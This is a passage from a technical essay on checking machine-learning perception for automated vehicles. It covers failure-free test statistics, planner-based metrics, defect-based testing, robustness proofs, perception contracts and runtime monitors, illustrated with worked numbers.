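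The reply is convincing only if reviewers receive enough detail. A reviewer who sees only a mAP of 0.91 and a note that YOLO has worked well in other cars cannot discover that the network never detects one kind of damaged sign. Reviewers must also be independent of the method. Hawkins helped write AMLAS, the stop sign example and the lane-centring study, so the agreement among these three documents on how to document requirements is not independent support for the approach.

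## How gaps are looked for: testing, proof and monitoring

Even a reviewer with complete records needs evidence of what the finished network does. Through verification, the reviewer can find violations of written requirements, but only validation can uncover requirements that are wrong or missing, such as one covering people in wheelchairs.

ISO/PAS 8800 defines validation more narrowly, which Hawkins summarises as confirming that the AI system meets its safety requirements once engineers have built it into the car. This check still relies on the written requirements, so a network could pass both verification and validation even if the documents omit wheelchair users. To find that gap, someone has to look at behaviour that the documents don't mention.

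### How much a failure-free test proves

Suppose a network fails on each test case with an unknown probability *p*, and testers try *n* independent cases without a failure. The probability of such a run is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

If the probability of a miss, *p*, were 3/*n*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials would be about e^(−3), or 5%, and it would be lower for any larger *p*. Testers who see no misses can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most 3/*n*. After 300 stop signs without a miss, the limit is 1%. A single miss among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

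The same rule applies to hours of operation. According to Braband and Schäbe, developers who relied only on a record of safe use would need 3 million failure-free hours for the lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, and 300 million for the highest, SIL 4. By the 3/*n* rule, these correspond to at most one dangerous failure in 1 million hours and one in 100 million hours. The SIL 4 figure matches the IEC 61508 limit for functions in continuous use, but the SIL 1 figure is ten times stricter than the standard's limit of one failure in 100,000 hours.

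A thousand test cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need 300 days to reach 3 million hours and 82 years to reach 300 million. If the network is retrained, the hours must be counted again from zero unless engineers can show that the old results still apply. Braband and Schäbe conclude that assessors will usually have to analyse the model itself.

The rule also requires independent cases, and successive video frames are not independent. If each pedestrian appears in *m* frames, and *ρ* is the correlation between failures in any two of those frames, statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

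*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Take a test on 300 pedestrians with 100 frames each, in which the network finds every pedestrian in all 30,000 frames:

| Correlation *ρ* | Effective sample size | Limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 2,752 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 594 | 0.51% |
| 1 | 300 | 1% |

Even a weak correlation makes the limit eleven times higher. Testers cannot estimate *ρ* from this test, because without any failures they cannot see how failures cluster. The cautious choice is to count people instead of frames. Even that may be too optimistic if all 300 people appear on the same street on the same afternoon.

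Finally, the test cases must occur in the same proportions as on the road. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a classifier's error rate is then equivalent to the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. But the people who create verification data often depart from those proportions on purpose. In Hawkins's stop sign example, they add images from the extremes of each condition, and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. These images help engineers find weaknesses, but the failure rate on them is not the failure rate on the road, so engineers need a separate test set to estimate that rate.

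### Metrics that repeat the loss function's mistakes

An error rate counts every mistake equally, and so do most training losses. If the test metric weights errors the same way as the loss, a good score shows only that training succeeded in minimising the loss. Of the two detectors described earlier, the first missed 2.0% of pedestrians and the second missed 1.5%, but the second missed half of those close to the car. A loss that weights all pedestrians equally still ranks the second detector higher, as does overall recall. A larger test set would only increase confidence in this wrong ranking.

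One remedy is to measure how errors change the car's plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice, once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones. The planner assigns probabilities to possible movements, and the metric is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two results:

sum over all movements of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*)

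Here *P* is a movement's probability given the labelled objects, and *Q* its probability given the detected ones. Suppose a planner has a 95% probability of braking if a nearby pedestrian is detected and 5% if not. The penalty for missing that person is 0.95 ln 19 − 0.05 ln 19, or 2.65. If detecting a distant pedestrian only raises the probability of braking from 5% to 10%, the penalty for missing that person is 0.02. The nearby pedestrian therefore counts about 130 times as much, although nobody chose a weight. When the researchers created scenes on which their metric and standard ones disagreed, people agreed with the planner-based metric 79% of the time.

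Such metrics can change which network a team chooses. Liao and colleagues' safety-oriented loss reduced planned collisions but slightly lowered the general detection score, so a team selecting by that score would have rejected the safer network.

A planner-based metric does not count perception errors that have no effect on the planner. If the planner does not respond to people standing at the kerb, failing to detect them does not change the score. Safety-weighted scores have a similar problem when developers use the same weights in training and testing. If they wrongly give cyclists little weight, errors in detecting cyclists will have little effect on either the training loss or the test score. It is safer for someone other than the developers to derive the test weights, starting from the hazards.

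### Tests aimed at weaknesses

Random tests seldom include rare conditions, so engineers also search for weaknesses deliberately. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts a method from software testing in which a good test case is one likely to reveal a defect. Engineers choose a measure of data quality linked to a type of defect and add test data until the measure reaches its target. They then check whether the network does worse on the new data, which would reveal a weakness.

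Sahu and Carlan first applied this to a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of the signs in the original images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. They also altered images with an adversarial attack, and the network mistook 25.8% of these for stop signs. It missed 98.3% of the signs in a third set of images, which they generated to activate combinations of neurons that the test data had never activated. This figure is the least relevant to road safety, because a camera might never record such images.

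Their second case was a network that marks railway tracks in images. They checked how many pairs of labels, such as a type of weather and a type of object, occurred together in at least one test image, and found 712 of 714 pairs (99.7%). But the weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with no label for fog. When they added artificial fog to every test image, the average overlap between the predicted and labelled areas fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Artificial camera noise reduced it to about 5%.

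The specification omitted fog, and the coverage figure of 99.7% did not reveal this gap because the measure counts only listed conditions. The measure also counts a pair as covered after a single image, which is not enough to measure performance. The experiments are also limited because artificial snow and fog may affect the network differently from real snow and fog.

Testing by subgroup revealed the chest drain problem in X-rays, but the 3/*n* rule means that each subgroup needs a large sample. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 300 independent signs without a miss. Doing this for each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions in the stop sign example would take 518,400 signs. With many groups, some will also pass by chance. If the true miss rate were exactly 1% in each of 100 groups, about five would still pass 300 trials without a miss. Engineers therefore have to choose a limited number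 of groups, preferably before they see the results.

### Simulating the errors instead of the images

Testing a network on images does not show how its errors affect the car's driving. SMIRK's developers ran the complete system in a simulator, but a network may behave differently on simulated images than on real ones. Engineers can avoid simulated images by using a perception error model. They measure a network's errors on real recordings and describe them statistically. The simulator then adds errors of the same kind to the true positions of all objects and sends the result to the driving software. Engineers can also make the errors larger or more frequent to see how much error the car tolerates.

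The model has to reproduce the timing of the errors as well as their frequency. Suppose a car avoids a collision if it detects the pedestrian in at least one of ten frames, and the detector misses 10% of frames on average. Two error models both match that average:

| Error model | Chance of a miss after a detection | Chance of a miss after a miss | Ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
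| Errors in bursts | 1.1% | 90% | 1 in 26 |

A simulation using the first model would almost never produce a crash, while one using the second would produce a crash in about one of every 26 encounters. If the real detector's errors come in bursts, the first simulation would greatly understate the risk of a crash.

This method is good for validating requirements because it can show that a permitted miss rate causes crashes. It can't reveal errors that are absent from the recordings or masked by labelling mistakes. If annotators overlooked the same people as the network, the error model won't count those people as misses.

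### What a robustness proof establishes

Tests examine one case at a time, whereas a formal proof can cover infinitely many similar cases at once. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, apply this to natural changes such as haze. They mix every pixel *x* with a haze colour *C*:

*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*

At *ε* = 0 the image is unchanged, and at *ε* = 1 it contains only haze. A program called a verifier searches for any haze level between 0 and a chosen limit at which a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. It represents the network as a set of linear equations and inequalities. Each ReLU neuron has two cases, one for negative inputs and one for positive, so a network with 1,000 of them has up to 2^1000 combinations, and the verifier has to rule these out in large groups. If it shows that no combination has a solution, no haze level up to the limit changes the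 network's answer for that image.

DeepCert also offers a faster test that tries single haze levels and halves the search interval each time. For one picture of a truck, this test put the first error at a level of 0.365, but the verifier found an error at 0.0723. The network classified the truck as a car at levels between about 0.07 and 0.15, correctly at 0.18, and as a bird at 0.365. The test missed the lower errors because it got a wrong answer at 0.5 and a right one at 0.25, so it tried no levels below 0.25. Such cases seem to be uncommon, since the test and the proof gave the same limits on the 30 speed limit signs that Paterson and colleagues checked both ways.

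The verifier could only be used on small networks, which classified 82% and 85% of the speed limit signs correctly. The best networks classified more than 98% correctly, but they were only tested, not verified. The choice of property also mattered. For one sign, two networks tolerated equally small arbitrary changes to the pixels, but one tolerated haze up to 0.45 and the other only up to 0.23.

A network's answer can also be stable without being based on the sign. For one of the seven speed limits, haze hardly affected the accuracy of the two best networks, because both gave that speed limit even when the image contained nothing but haze.

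### The haze result in the stop sign example

Hawkins uses DeepCert to check that fog does not make the stop sign detector worse than a competent human driver. A curve of mAP against haze shows that the chosen network, "Model 3b", keeps the required mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins describes DeepCert as providing both test and formal evidence, but this curve is a test result, because each proof in the DeepCert paper concerns a single image. That paper also has a network called Model 3B, which identifies speed limits in small cropped images. If the curve belongs to that network, it is not evidence that the detector can find stop signs in a street scene. The example also reports no measurements of human drivers in fog.

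A haze level of 0.5 is less fog than it sounds. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which 5% of a beam of light remains. The haze level of an object at distance *d*, when the visibility is *V*, is then about

*ε* = 1 − 0.05^(*d*/*V*)

For a sign 80 metres away, a fog level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. When visibility is 100 metres, the level at 80 metres is 0.91, and it falls to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres from the sign. That is too close for gentle braking, which takes about 32 metres at 50 km/h. The result would support using the system in light fog but not in thick fog, and engineers should record that limit among the known insufficiencies.

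### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved a great deal. Sahu and Carlan wrote in 2024 that formal methods were feasible only for networks with a few thousand neurons. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Its results on four groups of image networks were:

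| Network | Property | Cases | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, 138 million parameters | class stays the same when between one and all 150,528 input values change within set limits | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLOv2, images of 52 × 52 pixels | at least one box still reports the object | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Two vision transformers, up to 76,000 parameters | class stays the same when every value changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 200 | 123 | 0 |
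| Three traffic sign networks, up to 1.8 million parameters | class stays the same when values change by up to 1 to 15 units | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The largest network in the table was fully verified and the smallest were not, so network size alone no longer determines whether a proof is possible. The traffic sign networks are unusual because most of their parameters can only be +1 or −1. Two of the three classified more than 95% of ordinary German signs correctly, yet the verifier proved no cases for any of them and found counterexamples for most.

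The YOLO result is the closest to a real perception component, but SMIRK's images have more than 130 times as many pixels. The property also covers only the network's raw output, before non-maximum suppression, which could still delete the right box. It allows any number of false boxes.

Networks trained to be easy to verify tend to be less accurate. On small colour photographs, one such network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of all the images that the answer was right and would stay the same under changes of up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly.

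Engineers also need to know whether the verifier is right. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. The designers of that benchmark had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. On other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ACT for ten wrong or unsupported answers, and they penalised even the winner once. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

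### Why nobody can verify "is a pedestrian"

All these properties start from an image with a known label and require the network's answer to stay the same under small changes to that image. No verifier can check that a network finds every pedestrian, because no known rule specifies which pixel values show a pedestrian.

Robustness proofs rely on the labels to define what counts as a pedestrian. If an annotator overlooked someone in a wheelchair, a verifier can prove the network robust even though it consistently overlooks that person too. A network that answers "pedestrian" to every image would pass every robustness test on pedestrians. The proofs also don't cover images far from those chosen for verification.

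Some researchers use a second network to define the relevant images. In one competition benchmark, a generator turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle ahead, and another network estimates the distance from that picture. A verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the true distance over a range of inputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. This approach states the property in terms of distance instead of pixels, but the proof only covers pictures that the generator can produce, so it would not cover an overturned truck if the generator never draws one.

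### Perception contracts

To use a perception contract, engineers work out how large the perception errors can be before the controller can no longer keep the vehicle safe, and then check whether the network stays within that limit. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes earlier work that built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) also covers camera-based landing.

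The lane-centring study by Shahbeigi and colleagues provides numbers for a simple version. A centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on each side, and the perception error must stay within 0.66 metres. Let *y* be the car's true offset from the centre and *e* the perception error, and assume a basic controller that corrects a fraction *k* of the reported offset at each step:

*y*(next) = *y* − *k*(*y* + *e*) = (1 − *k*)*y* − *ke*

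If *y* and *e* are both between −0.66 and 0.66, the next offset can be at most (1 − *k*) × 0.66 + *k* × 0.66 = 0.66 metres. The same argument applies to every later step, so the car never comes closer than 0.29 metres to the edge of its lane. A real controller also has to deal with delays, bends and wind, but the proof would have the same form.

This proof covers the controller and holds for any network that satisfies the contract. It doesn't show that a given network satisfies it, which engineers usually check by testing. If 10,000 independent images produce no error above 0.66 metres, the 3/*n* rule limits the rate of such errors to 0.03%. At 30 frames a second, that still allows about one error every two minutes. This is why the study's actual requirement forbids only sustained errors.

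In one published case, a competition benchmark, verifiers could check the network as well. The network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers approximated it by linear formulas with an error margin, and the verifiers had to show that the network's output stays within that margin. Again a generator supplied the images, based on the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. Nine programs proved 59 of the 60 cases and found a counterexample in the last. To deal with the counterexample, the designers would have to widen the margin or improve the network. If they widened the margin, they would have to check again that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

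In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) tested a related method on a real quadcopter. They trained a model to convert each estimate from the vision software into a set of positions that contains the true one with high probability. A controller that allowed for the whole set landed the quadcopter safely on its pad, but the baseline controller that did not use the set failed.

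Contracts avoid the problem of defining a pedestrian in pixels, because they compare the output with the true state of the world. They suit quantities such as position and distance, but are harder to use when the network misses a person completely, because that error can't be measured in metres. Engineers usually check contracts with data, so the result also depends on which conditions someone thought to record.

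### Runtime monitors

Some gaps will remain when the car goes on sale, so many systems include a monitor that checks the perception component during use. The monitor in Hu's *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), a General Motors study, checks for four kinds of fault. It detects missing data by the lack of variation within an image, frozen data by the lack of change between images, and delays by the processing time. These checks don't require knowing what a pedestrian looks like, but to find wrong detections the monitor needs a reference, such as another sensor, another vehicle or a shared map.

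Hu's comparison with the reference also involves choosing weights. It multiplies the IoU by a class-similarity score, which is 0.9 for a car and a truck, so a car found with an IoU of 0.8 but reported as a truck scores 0.72. The monitor then averages over all objects. As with an unweighted loss, missing one object in ten therefore has the same effect on the result whether that object is 5 or 50 metres away.

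*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a monitor that checks a network's output against a written rule. Any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang tested the monitor on 200 simulated drives with a YOLO detector. The detector broke the safety requirement in 31 of the 100 difficult drives, which had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one drive, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it was tracking had disappeared.

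With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be as low as 79%. The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, and Yang and Wang calculate an upper limit of 3.6% for the false-alarm rate. The 3/*n* rule gives 3% because it allows a 5% chance of error on one side, while their two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each. At 3.6%, the monitor could trigger a needless emergency stop about once every 28 drives.

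In both missed cases, the detector had classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so the monitor did not apply it to these two. Yang and Wang treat this as a gap in the monitor's specification and propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must not be classified as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it has the true class of every object. A car on the road would need another source of information, such as a sensor that detects body heat.

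Other monitors detect unfamiliar inputs. Sahu and Carlan's monitor rejects images that activate neurons in patterns absent from the training data. Among the snowy stop signs it accepted, the miss rate was 7.9%, down from 32.6%. They do not state how many images it rejected, and a monitor that rejected nearly all snowy images would be of little use in winter. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should judge monitors by how well they catch wrong predictions, because a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. For example, SMIRK's check for unfamiliar objects rejected more than 2,700 pedestrians whom the detector had correctly found.

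A monitor trained on the same data as the network can share its gaps, which makes the data a common cause of failure. Whether it does depends on the kind of gap. If the training images contain no wheelchairs, a wheelchair user may look unfamiliar and trigger the monitor. If the images contain many wheelchair users whom the annotators did not label, the monitor will treat them as normal and the network will treat them as background. The same happens if the training loss gave too little weight to a familiar group. To catch these errors, a monitor needs information that does not depend on the same labels and loss, such as radar data or a physical rule.

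### Which methods can find which gaps

Most of these methods reveal a wrong output but not its cause. To find the cause, engineers can change one thing at a time, such as the loss weights, the output grid or the number of parameters. They should train each version with several random seeds, because runs of the same version can also differ.

| Method | Loss function | Architecture | Capacity | Requirements |
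|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests scored by mAP | hides wrong priorities that mAP shares | finds limits that matter often | finds a general shortage, but can hide losses in rare groups | finds violations, but not omissions |
| Safety-weighted or planner-based metrics | find wrong priorities if their weights come from elsewhere | find limits that change the car's plan | find losses that change the car's plan | can show that a requirement ignores severity |
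| Subgroup and defect-based tests | find neglected groups that someone has listed | find problems with crowds or small objects if testers include them | find weak rare groups, given enough examples | find missing conditions that testers think of |
| Simulation with perception error models | shows which errors cause crashes | shows the effect of errors already measured | shows the effect of errors already measured | can show that a permitted error rate is too high |
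| Robustness proofs | cannot judge priorities | find sensitivity to small changes, usually without the clean-up step | find unstable answers near chosen images | cannot find omissions |
| Perception contracts | find errors too large for the controller | find errors too large for the controller | find errors too large for the controller | supply error limits, if the model of the vehicle is right |
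| Runtime monitors | catch some errors if their information is independent | catch flickering or vanishing objects | catch some unfamiliar inputs | can reveal missing rules after a failure |
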